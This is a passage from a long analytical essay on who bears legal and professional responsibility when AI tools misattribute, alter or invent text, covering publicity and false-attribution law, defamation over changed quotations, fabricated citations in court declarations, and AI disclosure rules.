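Angwin's main claims rest on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name or likeness. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes this right from copyright, which concerns whether a company copied someone's work. Angwin doesn't have to show that Grammarly copied a sentence of hers or that the advice was bad.

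She relies on three versions of the right, and claims unjust enrichment as an alternative.

| Law | What she must show |
|---|---|
| California common law | Superhuman used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and this injured her |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | It knowingly used her name in a product, or to sell one, without her prior consent |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | It used her name in New York for advertising or trade without her written consent |

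Lack of consent should be easy to prove, since Superhuman apparently never asked for it. Knowledge could be a little harder to prove. Mehrotra said the tool used other companies' LLMs to find suggestions inspired by influential people, so Superhuman might argue that nobody there chose Angwin's name. That argument seems weak, because the company designed the feature to put real people's names on comments. In New York, she needs to prove knowledge only to get exemplary damages, which are meant to punish.

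Superhuman may have a better argument about which law applies. New York courts usually decide publicity claims under the law of the plaintiff's home state, and Angwin lives in New York. That rule could defeat her California claims, which is presumably why she stresses in the complaint that Superhuman built and ran the tool in California.

The company could also raise a free speech defense, since California law protects a use that transforms someone's likeness into something substantially new. The maker of Reface, an app that puts users' faces on celebrities' bodies, tried that defense against Kyland Young, a reality television contestant. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss Young's claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) reports that an appeals court upheld that decision.

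The closest precedent in New York is a July 2025 ruling, from the court where Angwin sued, that let two voice actors pursue publicity claims against Lovo, a company that sold AI clones of their voices. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the judge dismissed their copyright claims over the clones because copyright protects a recording, not the qualities of a voice. An editor's judgment is harder to recognize than a voice, but readers didn't need to recognize it because Grammarly printed the editor's name.

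Using someone's name in a commercial product doesn't always support a legal claim. In *Cat Brooks v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2021), a federal judge in California dismissed a publicity claim over dossiers about people that the company sold through a database, because it wasn't using their names to promote something else. The judge let some other claims proceed. Angwin's case looks stronger because experts' names made Grammarly's advice more attractive. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (2026) describes this as a person's identity becoming part of what is sold.

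No court seems to have ruled on Angwin's claims yet. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge and, as of June, showed no coverage beyond the filing. If she wins, the award may depend on how much Superhuman profited from the names. Section 3344 guarantees each person at least $750, or only $225,000 for 300 people. The complaint alleges that Superhuman earned millions from subscriptions that included Expert Review, but if few subscribers used it, the company can argue that little of that money came from the experts' names.

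An expert elsewhere in the United States might have no claim. Angwin has said that at least 25 states have similar statutes, according to Legal Reader. But in an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why Sue Grammarly* (2026), she complains that some states cover only advertising and others only celebrities. The No Fakes Act, a bill in Congress, wouldn't help such an expert, because it deals with digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance, not comments with a name beside them.

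Publicity law is also much less useful against a publisher. The New York statute lets publishers use an author's name on works she has sold with her name attached. A publisher would probably argue that this exception covers an AI summary, and the author would probably reply that the summary isn't her work.

Courts also tend to exempt news and other matters of public interest. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger v. Omni* (1990) on the purpose of the New York law, but the family who brought that case lost. A magazine had used a photograph of the parents and their six children to illustrate an article about fertility research, and the court found the photograph closely enough related to the article for the exemption to apply. A newspaper that puts a reporter's name on an AI version of her story could make a similar argument.

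### The impostor in Science

In June 2026, *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the byline of Caroline Williams, an established freelance journalist in Britain. Williams hadn't written it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that an impostor had used her name and past articles to pitch it. The editors and interviewees had dealt with the impostor only by email. An AI detector later indicated that the pitch and first draft relied heavily on AI.

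Editors at other magazines had received similar pitches and warned Williams, who posted screenshots on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw her warning in September, and the magazine removed the article. "We were conned," said John Travis, its managing news editor.

In most of the other disputes, the publisher knew where the text came from, but *Science* thought it had Williams's agreement because it thought it was talking to her. Sending a reporter a draft for approval helps a newspaper avoid putting her name on something she hasn't seen, but an impostor can approve the draft. A video call, or an email to an address on the writer's own website, would be a better check.

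The article was accurate, so correcting the facts wouldn't have helped Williams. She worried that editors who had received the fake pitches might now have her on a mental "do not touch" list. A publicity claim against *Science* would probably fail, since a byline on a news article isn't an advertisement. She would have a better claim against the impostor, but would first have to find out who it was.

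### False attribution and the right of integrity

British law deals more directly with a false byline. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. They don't have to show that the work was bad, or even that they are a writer.

Even a deceived publisher can infringe this right by issuing printed copies with the false byline. If the publisher only puts the work online, the claimant must show that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the attribution was false. *Science* would therefore have faced little risk of liability for its website until somebody warned it. A British claim would cover only acts in Britain.

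Older cases suggest how courts might treat AI text. In *Noah v Shuba* (1991), a magazine quoted a guide to hygienic skin piercing by the epidemiologist Norman Noah but included sentences he hadn't written. The High Court found that the magazine had falsely attributed the passage to him, even though most of the words were his. The ruling could help an expert whose quotation an AI has partly rewritten.

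Labelling the true source of the words doesn't necessarily defeat a claim. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the Evening Standard printed spoof diaries of the politician Alan Clark under his name and photograph. The articles named the journalist who wrote them, but Clark won because many readers would still have taken him for the author. A small note about AI under a reporter's byline could fail for the same reason. A single comment like "Sharpen the opening" may be too short to count as a literary work, so section 84 might not have helped the experts in Grammarly's tool.

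False attribution is closely related to the moral rights of authors, which protect an author's connection with her work even after she has sold the copyright. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires member countries to protect two of these rights. The right of attribution lets an author claim authorship of her work. The right of integrity lets her object to changes that would harm her honor or reputation.

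Section 80 of the British act implements the right of integrity. The author must show that somebody added to, deleted from, altered or adapted her work, and that the result distorts it or otherwise damages her honor or reputation. Her own distress isn't enough, because the court judges the damage objectively. If a publisher's AI changed "was associated with" to "reduces" throughout the epidemiologist's book, she could argue that the change made her look incompetent. She would probably lose if the AI had only made her sentences duller.

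The right doesn't cover a work written for a newspaper, magazine or "similar periodical", and a scholarly journal may well count as one. It doesn't cover translations either, including poor AI translations into Thai. An author can also waive the right in writing, and publishing contracts often include a waiver. It is also unclear whether a derivative version, such as a summary, alters the article at all when it appears beside the unchanged original.

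### Why American writers have less protection

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 on the theory that its existing laws protected authors' moral rights well enough. The following year, Congress created explicit rights of attribution and integrity, but only for visual art such as paintings and sculptures. These rights sometimes let a sculptor stop the owner of her statue from mutilating it. They don't cover books, newspapers or magazines, so an epidemiologist has no equivalent right over her paper.

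The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, once gave writers some help. In *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976), the comedy group Monty Python objected after a television network cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute program. An appeals court held that broadcasting the shortened version as the group's work probably misrepresented them, and that the cuts probably infringed the group's copyright. A writer might seem able to make the same argument against a publisher's AI summary.

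But the Supreme Court made that argument much harder in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). It held that the act's ban on misstating the "origin" of goods refers to whoever produced the physical goods, not to the author of the ideas or words in them. Courts have since rejected many complaints about missing or misplaced author credits.

An expert can still claim false endorsement under the same act. She must show that someone used her name commercially in a way likely to confuse consumers about whether she was connected with a product or had approved it. The claim suits cases like Expert Review. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that a scholar's appearance in the tool "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to".

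Angwin didn't make this claim, perhaps because it requires proof of confusion and the publicity claims don't. Superhuman would have pointed to its disclaimer and to the word "inspired". But Futurism's *Called Out* reports that Patel told Mehrotra the check marks beside the names had made them look official. A court would have to decide which of these details users noticed.

Obscurity is another obstacle. In *Electra v. 59 Murray Enterprises* (2021), a strip club had used models' photographs in its advertising, but the models lost their false-endorsement claims largely because too few people recognized them. Unlike Stephen King, many of the academics in Grammarly's tool might have the same problem.

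Publications have done better in court than individuals. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) notes that several newspapers have sued over AI output that credits them with content they didn't write. In April 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss such claims by the New York Daily News and related papers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The papers argued that the false credits diluted their trademarks. Only owners of famous marks can bring a dilution claim, and an epidemiologist's name would almost never qualify as one.

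In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, another New York judge ruled in November 2025 that publishers could pursue Lanham Act claims over articles that Cohere's AI model had invented and attributed to them. McClatchy, one of the publishers, was therefore objecting to AI text under its newspapers' names a few months before some of those newspapers put reporters' names on AI text. The situations differ because McClatchy's reporters had at least done the reporting, but the company evidently understood why a false credit matters. Both rulings let the claims continue without deciding who was right.

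### Altered quotations

An expert who objects to the words attributed to her, not just the use of her name, may have a claim for defamation. In the United States, she must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about her, was sufficiently at fault, and harmed her reputation. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence.

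The leading case on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst and former projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives, sued the magazine and its writer Janet Malcolm over quotations in a profile of him. Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews, but some of the quotations weren't on the tapes. She said they came from conversations she hadn't recorded.

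Masson was a public figure, so the Supreme Court had to decide when changing someone's words amounts to knowing falsity. It held that a deliberate alteration does so only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The Court refused to count every change beyond correcting grammar, since reporters often have to tidy up speech or reconstruct it from notes. It also rejected the appeals court's view that a writer may put a rational interpretation of an ambiguous remark between quotation marks.

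Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he changed his middle name because the new one "sounded better". On tape he had said that he just liked it, and the Court considered the difference immaterial. She also quoted him as saying that colleagues regarded him as an "intellectual gigolo". The nearest remark on tape was that he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with, and the Court held that a jury could find this materially different. The jury that finally decided the case in 1994 found for Malcolm. It found that two of the quotations were false, but did not find that she had known this or been reckless about it.

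Suppose a newspaper interviews the epidemiologist, who repeats the sentence from her paper: "In our sample of 212 men over 60, the drug was associated with fewer falls." An AI could change the quotation in several ways.

| Printed as her words | Is the change material? |
|---|---|
| "The drug was linked to fewer falls among the 212 men over 60 in our sample." | Almost certainly not |
| "The drug may have reduced falls in our sample." | Arguable, because it suggests a cause but keeps some doubt |
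| "The drug reduces falls in older adults." | Probably, because it turns an association into a cause and extends it to women |

A material change to an expert's words supports a defamation claim only if the altered words also damage her reputation. Most newspaper readers would think no less of a scientist for saying that a drug works, but her colleagues might. American courts can consider what a respectable minority would think, so she has an arguable claim.

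Defamation law protects her reputation, so she would have almost no case if the AI made her sound too cautious, as GPT-6-astra did to the researchers in Liao and colleagues' experiments. The quotation "We do not claim that the drug has any effect" could badly misstate her view without making anyone think less of her. The first quotation in the table wouldn't give her a claim either, although she never agreed to it.

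### When nobody meant to change the words

*Masson* assumes that the person who altered the quotation knew what the speaker had said. If an AI changes the words, perhaps nobody involved has that knowledge. The model has no knowledge or doubts in the legal sense, the tool maker has never seen the sentence, and the reporter may believe the quotation is exact. The change of meaning still makes the quotation false, but it no longer shows that anyone knew it was false.

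A reporter's liability could depend on what he asked the AI to do. If he asks it to "make this quote punchier", he has deliberately changed the speaker's words, even if the AI chose the new ones. If he then compares the result with the original and prints it, *Masson* applies fairly easily. But a reporter who asks for exact quotations and gets paraphrases, as happened at Ars Technica, is probably negligent if he doesn't check them. Negligence may be enough for a claim by a private person, but a public figure such as Pierre Poilievre would have to show that the reporter actually doubted the words.

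Evidence of a writer's state of mind may be easier to get than in older cases. Quinn Emanuel points out that a user's prompts can record what he was thinking when he produced the false text. In *Masson*, the jury had to judge Malcolm's state of mind partly from disputed notes. If a reporter used an AI tool, a jury could read his prompt asking whether a quotation was real and learn that he printed it without waiting for the answer.

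Suing the tool maker is harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and its answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because he had a copy of the real complaint, had seen warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, and had realized that this one was.

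The court also found that OpenAI wasn't at fault. It rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make things up is enough to show negligence or actual malice, and gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. The ruling concerned a false statement about Walters, not words attributed to him, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. But an expert suing over an invented quotation would face the same defenses.

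Those warnings could hurt a newspaper that relies on the tool. They helped OpenAI because the journalist had read them, but the newspaper's readers see only the quotation, without the warnings. A reporter who prints the tool's output unchecked after being told that it makes things up also looks more careless than one who was never warned.

The law is less clear once the expert has complained. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its AI continued to link him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol after he had told the company this was false. The case could have clarified whether ignoring a complaint proves fault, but the parties settled that August. Courts normally look at what a publisher knew when it published, so a complaint about an old quotation may not help much. But if the newspaper uses the quotation again in a new article, it can no longer say it didn't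 know.

In England, an expert suing for defamation doesn't have to prove that the publisher was at fault, so the absence of human intent is much less of an obstacle. She must still show serious harm to her reputation. The publisher can defend itself by showing that the words were substantially true, or that it reasonably believed publishing them was in the public interest. A newspaper that never checked the quotation may have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable.

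### Contract

If an expert's own publisher is the operator, her contract is often more useful than any of these claims. She has to show that the publisher broke a promise and that this caused her a loss, but not that readers were confused or that anyone thinks less of her. A promise not to change her wording without approval covers even harmless edits.

The contract can also defeat an expert's claim. If she signed something like the Knopf clause, which allows AI to generate book club questions, she can't object when the publisher does so. She might still object if it used the same permission to rewrite a chapter. Monty Python won its argument over the cuts partly because its agreement with the BBC strictly limited changes to the scripts, so when the BBC licensed the program, it couldn't pass on a right to edit that it didn't have.

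An expert who runs the AI herself has an even weaker claim, and the tool maker's terms usually warn of errors and limit the maker's liability. If she publishes the AI's sentence "The drug reduces falls in older adults" without reading it closely, she will rarely have anyone to sue.

Under the current version of the Creative Commons Attribution license, people who adapt a paper can't suggest that its author endorses the result. If the author granted the license herself, she can also ask for her name to be removed from an adapted version, and the adapter must comply as far as is reasonably practicable. This doesn't protect readers, because the adapted text stays online.

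Damages are the weak point of a contract claim, because an academic can rarely prove that a bad summary cost her money. A contract can avoid this problem by naming the remedy, such as requiring the publisher to take down an AI summary within two working days of the author's complaint and leave it down until she approves a new one.

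## Who answers for errors the AI introduced

A contract can specify who has to take down a bad AI summary, but most don't, so people fall back on the customs of their profession. In research publishing, the named authors answer for the whole paper, whatever software they used.

### The rule for authors

According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are therefore responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, adds that an AI can't declare conflicts of interest or manage a copyright agreement. It holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool".

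The ACM takes the same position and attaches penalties. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, which reproduces the ACM's revised policy for a 2027 conference, makes all named authors accountable for problematic content "regardless of the source". If the ACM finds integrity problems caused by AI, it can reject the paper before publication or retract it afterward.

The rule covers authors who didn't use the AI themselves. If one of the epidemiologist's co-authors pastes the falls sentence into a chatbot and it returns "The drug reduces falls in older adults", all of them answer for that claim. ACM (2023) said in an earlier version of its policy, though, that it wouldn't necessarily hold all authors equally accountable. ICMJE expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, so the group should at least be able to work out who used the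 chatbot.

Publishers and editors mostly justify the rule by arguing that authors must be accountable for what they write and an AI can't be, according to Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes editors of bioethics journals. That is a good reason not to list ChatGPT as an author, but it shows only that some human has to answer for errors, not that the author has to. The general principles of ICMJE's AI guidance leave this open, since they make "humans" ultimately responsible for accuracy and address authors, reviewers, editors and publishers.

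Other arguments for holding the author responsible are stronger. A reader who doubts that the drug reduces falls needs somebody to ask, and can't find out whose model edited which paragraph. The epidemiologist has the data, knows what she meant, and can refuse to sign. If she knows she will answer for every sentence she approves, she has a strong reason to read them all, and a careless author can't escape responsibility by blaming the software.

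In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a general co-chair of an ACM conference argues that an author can't blame an LLM any more than they could blame Excel or a confused co-author. An AI wrote most of the post, in about an hour including proofreading, and the co-chair took full responsibility for it. But the co-chair expects research agents to make so many decisions that authors may not know in detail what the AI did. Authors would then be accountable for choices they had never seen. The co-chair proposes keeping detailed logs of things like prompts, code changes and drafted sections.

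The rule's wording also doesn't clearly cover errors that a publisher's AI adds after an author has submitted her paper. ICMJE refers to "submitted material", COPE to the authors' "manuscript" and the ACM to the "submission". The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, makes authors responsible for "all content submitted", as quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

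ICMJE's last condition for authorship comes closer, because it makes authors accountable for "all aspects of the work". But ICMJE describes this as ensuring that questions about accuracy are "appropriately investigated and resolved". An author can do that without accepting blame for a sentence that someone else's software wrote.

### Jeff Hancock's invented citations

Courts hold expert witnesses to a stricter version of the rule, because witnesses swear that their text is true. In 2024, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended a state law against election deepfakes in federal court with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. Hancock had cited two articles that don't exist and given the wrong authors for a third.

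The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) describes how this happened, based on Hancock's account to the court. He wrote bullet points with "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later, then asked GPT-4o to turn them into a short paragraph. GPT-4o replaced the placeholders with invented references, and Hancock didn't notice. A copyeditor would have queried each placeholder. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he had meant to replace one of the placeholders with a reference to his own article.

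Hancock apologized and accepted that he had failed to check the references, but said he stood by all his substantive points. Ellison's office said it hadn't known about the false citations and had relied on Hancock to draft the substance and find the literature. It asked for permission to file a corrected version.

Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to consider either version of Hancock's sworn statement. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, dated January 10, 2025, she accepted that he had made an innocent mistake and didn't fault him for using AI. But she held that citing fake sources under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his claims were accurate. She was particularly troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic papers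 but hadn't done so for a sworn statement.

Replacing the invented references with real ones might not have fixed the declaration. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), lawyers for Kohls and Franson argued that one of the replacements didn't support the claim it was cited for. Hancock had written in the declaration that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. The replacement was an editorial of his own, in which he reported that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, though he speculated that deepfakes could have a greater impact. The lawyers were arguing their clients' case, and Provinzino didn't rule on the point. If they were right, the invented reference had made a doubtful claim look well supported, which is more serious than a wrong footnote.

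Provinzino believed Ellison's office about the false citations, but she reminded its lawyers that they have a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what they file. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

The damage to Ellison's case was limited, and Hancock's reputation suffered much more. Provinzino admitted the declaration of Ellison's other expert, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* shows that on the same day she refused to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that refusal because Franson had waited 16 months to ask.

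### Olivia Chen's footnote

A group of music publishers led by Concord is suing Anthropic for copyright infringement. In 2025, the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of prompts to Claude and its answers Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, gave a declaration about the statistics, with a footnote citing "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, an article that doesn't exist.

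ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reports how Ivana Dukanovic of Latham & Watkins, the law firm representing Anthropic, explained a faulty citation. The firm had used Claude to format the citation. Claude kept the real article's link, journal, volume, page numbers and year, but gave the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed the error, which Dukanovic called "an honest mistake".

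The music publishers objected that Dukanovic's statement couldn't show how Chen had prepared her declaration. They also pointed out that the real article included margins of error between 10% and 50%, while Chen had proposed 25%. As in Hancock's case, correcting the false reference raised the question whether the real article supported the claim.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) on May 23, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert’s Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that she found it unclear how a manual check could have missed the error. She struck the paragraph containing the citation and kept the rest, but said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen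 strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025), she set the sample at 5 million records; Anthropic had wanted 1 million and the publishers 25 million.

By Dukanovic's account, the lawyers operated the AI and Chen had nothing to do with the error, but her declaration still lost credibility. Dukanovic's admission didn't fully clear her, because later that year Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) attributed the mistake to the expert's own use of Claude to format her citations. People tend to remember whose name was on the document, even when someone else has publicly taken the blame.

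### When the person blamed had little control

Chen's case makes a rival view attractive, that responsibility depends on control. The people who should answer for an error are then those who chose the tool, could have checked its output and profited from using it. Profit is the weakest test, because almost everyone gains something. Even an author whose publisher runs the AI may get her paper out sooner. The other two tests distinguish well between the two witnesses. Hancock, who was paid $600 an hour for his declaration, chose GPT-4o and could have looked up three references. Chen apparently did not choose the tool, although she could have read her footnotes.

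This view is meant to prevent an injustice that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a person can take the blame for an automated system's failure over which they had little control, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they received much of the blame.

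An expert is in a similar position if her employer or publisher asks her to approve AI text without giving her enough time or information to check it. Doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed most of the errors, so a hospital that relies on doctors' checks alone should expect serious errors to get through. It would be unfair to treat each one as the doctor's personal failing. A review can make someone look responsible without giving them much control. At McClatchy, management cited the reporters' review when defending the article about Eric Swalwell.

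This doesn't excuse everyone who misses an error. Whether the expert is responsible depends on whether she could reasonably have done the work needed to catch it. Searching for an article's title takes seconds, but finding one changed verb among hundreds of edits, with no list of the changes, could take hours.

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann and colleagues described another way that using AI can seem unfair to the user. Someone who produces a good text with an LLM deserves less credit than if they had written it alone, because it took less skill and effort, but they can still deserve full blame for a harmful text if they were careless. Colleagues who know that a chatbot turned the epidemiologist's notes into an elegant abstract won't praise her prose, but they will blame her if the abstract says the drug prevents falls.

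A person can deserve little praise for a text she barely worked on and still deserve blame for not reading it, so this asymmetry between credit and blame isn't necessarily unfair. It becomes unfair when somebody else runs the AI and gets the benefits. A publisher might gain readers from a lively summary of the falls study, while the epidemiologist gets angry emails from geriatricians. Kathy Vetter presented bylines on McClatchy's AI versions as credit for the reporters, but a byline can also lead readers to blame the reporter for the AI's errors.

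### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Defenders of the authors' rule can reply that a system in which everyone is partly responsible may leave nobody answerable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Suppose "reduces" appears in the published paper on falls. The epidemiologist points out that the word wasn't in her manuscript. The publisher says it sent her a proof, its contractor says it used the settings the publisher requested, and the tool maker says its terms warn of errors. All of them may be right, but a doctor who wants to know whether the drug works still has no answer.

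The author can lose the most from such a standoff. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that COPE's new guidelines tell journals to retract work when accountability is uncertain. COPE was mainly concerned with fraud, such as papers from companies that sell fake research, and a sensible editor wouldn't retract a sound paper over a production error. Still, the author is in a weak position if nobody will account for some of the paper's text.

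Several people can each be fully responsible for the same error. Provinzino's treatment of the Minnesota declaration is a useful model. Hancock had to answer for what he signed, and the lawyers had their own duty to check it, which they couldn't hand over to him. Some areas of law go further and let an injured person recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, without waiting for them to settle the shares among themselves.

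A journal could do something similar. ICMJE already expects the corresponding author to be available for questions after publication. Readers could keep writing to her, and the publisher could promise to correct and explain, at its own expense, any errors its tools introduced. Readers would still know whom to ask, which is the best feature of the authors' rule, but she wouldn't have to take the blame for every error.

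Such a promise works only if someone can trace the error. The epidemiologist should keep the version she submitted, and the publisher should record each later change, because memory isn't enough. Hancock told the court that he couldn't remember exactly what he had typed into ChatGPT, and the opposing lawyers replied that ChatGPT keeps a log.

Responsibility is hardest to assign to tool makers, because they have more influence than anyone over how often a model alters claims but never see the individual sentences it alters. Their terms of service generally leave the checking to the user. In its consumer terms of December 2024, for example, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it or sharing it, and limited its own liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

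These terms bind the person who accepted them. If a publisher ran the tool, the epidemiologist may never have agreed to them, so they wouldn't directly limit her own claim. She would still need a legal basis for it, and Mark Walters's failed lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that this could be difficult.

Tool makers can accept more responsibility when customers insist on it. Several promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. A large publisher that buys AI copyediting for thousands of papers could ask for a similar promise about edits that change what a paper claims, or at least for a discount when a test finds too many of them. A single author lacks this bargaining power, which is another reason to expect more of the publisher when it chooses the tool.

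### Three duties and one sentence

Much of the disagreement over who answers for an error comes from treating three burdens as one: correcting the record, losing reputation and possibly paying damages. These can fall on different people, as when a newspaper corrects a story, readers lose trust in the reporter and an insurer pays the claim.

Under both the authors' rule and the control view, an expert who uses AI on her own draft answers for the errors it introduces. The epidemiologist who pastes in her sentence and publishes "The drug reduces falls in older adults" chose the tool, could have compared the two sentences, and signed the text. She would have a reasonable complaint against the tool maker only if it had promised something specific, such as a grammar mode that never changes the meaning.

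The views conflict when the publisher's AI makes the change and she misses it in the proof. Under the authors' rule, she answers for the sentence because she approved it. On the control view, the publisher chose the AI, may have saved the cost of a human copyeditor and decided how to show her the changes. How it showed them should matter a lot. If the proof came with the query "Did you mean to claim a cause?" and she answered yes, the error is mainly hers. If the new verb was one of 300 unmarked changes and she had a week to find them, the publisher deserves most of the blame. The publisher deserves all of the blame if its software changed the verb after she approved the proof.

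When a publisher puts the sentence in a summary the epidemiologist has never seen, she hasn't approved it. ICMJE makes editors responsible for the accuracy of such summaries, so here too the publishing rules hold whoever controls the text responsible. She may be the only person who notices the mistake, but reporting it is a favor to the publisher and shouldn't take her weeks, as it took Madison Williams-Hoffman with Elsevier's question-and-answer box. If a newspaper's AI invents the sentence as a quotation, the newspaper has to answer for it. The epidemiologist may want to deny publicly that she said it, but she isn't obliged to correct it.

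A fair allocation might therefore look like this:

| Who ran the AI | Who should correct the record | Whose reputation should suffer | Who should pay for any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert, on her own draft | The expert reports the error, and the publisher issues the correction | The expert's | The expert |
| The publisher, before publication | The publisher, with the expert checking the new wording | Mainly the publisher's, unless it clearly pointed out the change | The publisher, or both if she approved a change it had pointed out |
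| The publisher, in a summary | The publisher | The publisher's | The publisher |
| An outsider, in a false quotation | The outsider | The outsider's | The outsider |

Correcting the error is the most urgent of the three duties and shouldn't wait until people agree on who was at fault. Whoever controls the web page can replace "reduces" with "was associated with" the same day, as long as someone who knows the study confirms the wording. An expert who helps with the correction isn't admitting that she caused the error.

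Readers decide whose reputation suffers for an error, and they usually know only the name on the text. The wording of the correction can influence them, though. "The authors regret the error" suggests that the epidemiologist overstated her results. "An AI tool used by the publisher changed this sentence after the authors submitted it" protects her and alerts other authors to check their proofs. Publishers have an incentive to prefer the first version, so it makes sense for authors to ask to see the notice before it appears.

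Damages are rarer, because the epidemiologist will often have no legal claim. A patient who took the drug because of the false sentence and suffered a side effect would also find it hard to sue. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. An appeals court ruled against them, holding that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors' books are accurate. That reasoning fits a journal that printed an author's own mistake, but it fits much less well if the journal's AI wrote the sentence, because the publisher can't say it relied on the author.

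## What readers are told, and what disclosure achieves

Readers can learn about the AI from a disclosure when they first read the text, whereas a correction comes only after something has gone wrong. Many journals, the European Union and California now require people to disclose AI use in some cases, but authors often ignore these rules, which also have large exceptions.

### Grammar, rewriting and generation

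Disclosure rules often treat using AI to correct commas differently from having it write the article, but rewrites that fall between the two are difficult cases.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers could not identify a policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

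Of the journals that allowed AI, 96.8% permitted it for writing and editing, but only 62.9% for checking language and grammar. A journal that lets AI rewrite a paragraph is unlikely to forbid it from correcting grammar, so the lower figure probably reflects policies that don't mention grammar, which leave authors to guess whether the rules cover a grammar check.

Publishers also word their disclosure rules differently. ICMJE asks authors to disclose AI use at any stage of the process. Springer Nature asks for disclosure after "extensive copy editing", so an author has to judge whether her own editing was extensive. According to He and Bu, *Science* allows AI writing assistance if authors declare it.

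Newspapers are less likely to have a public rule. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, looked for AI policies on the websites of 200 newspapers and found 14. Twelve allowed AI, and one of those required journalists to disclose "the use of AI and its limitations". The other two banned it. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, calls producing content with generative AI "unacceptable in all circumstances" and warns staff that they can be fired for it, which gives a reporter who breaks the rule a strong reason not to tell readers.

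### The European Union's labeling rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires tool makers to put machine-readable marks in AI output so that software can detect it. Article 50(4) requires organizations that use AI to label some published text for readers. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) explain both duties.

Tool makers don't have to mark "standard editing", such as correcting grammar and spelling or lightly polishing the style. They must mark summaries, and paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning. AI translations are exempt, although experiments by Mohamed and colleagues showed how much meaning can change when a model repeatedly translates a text.

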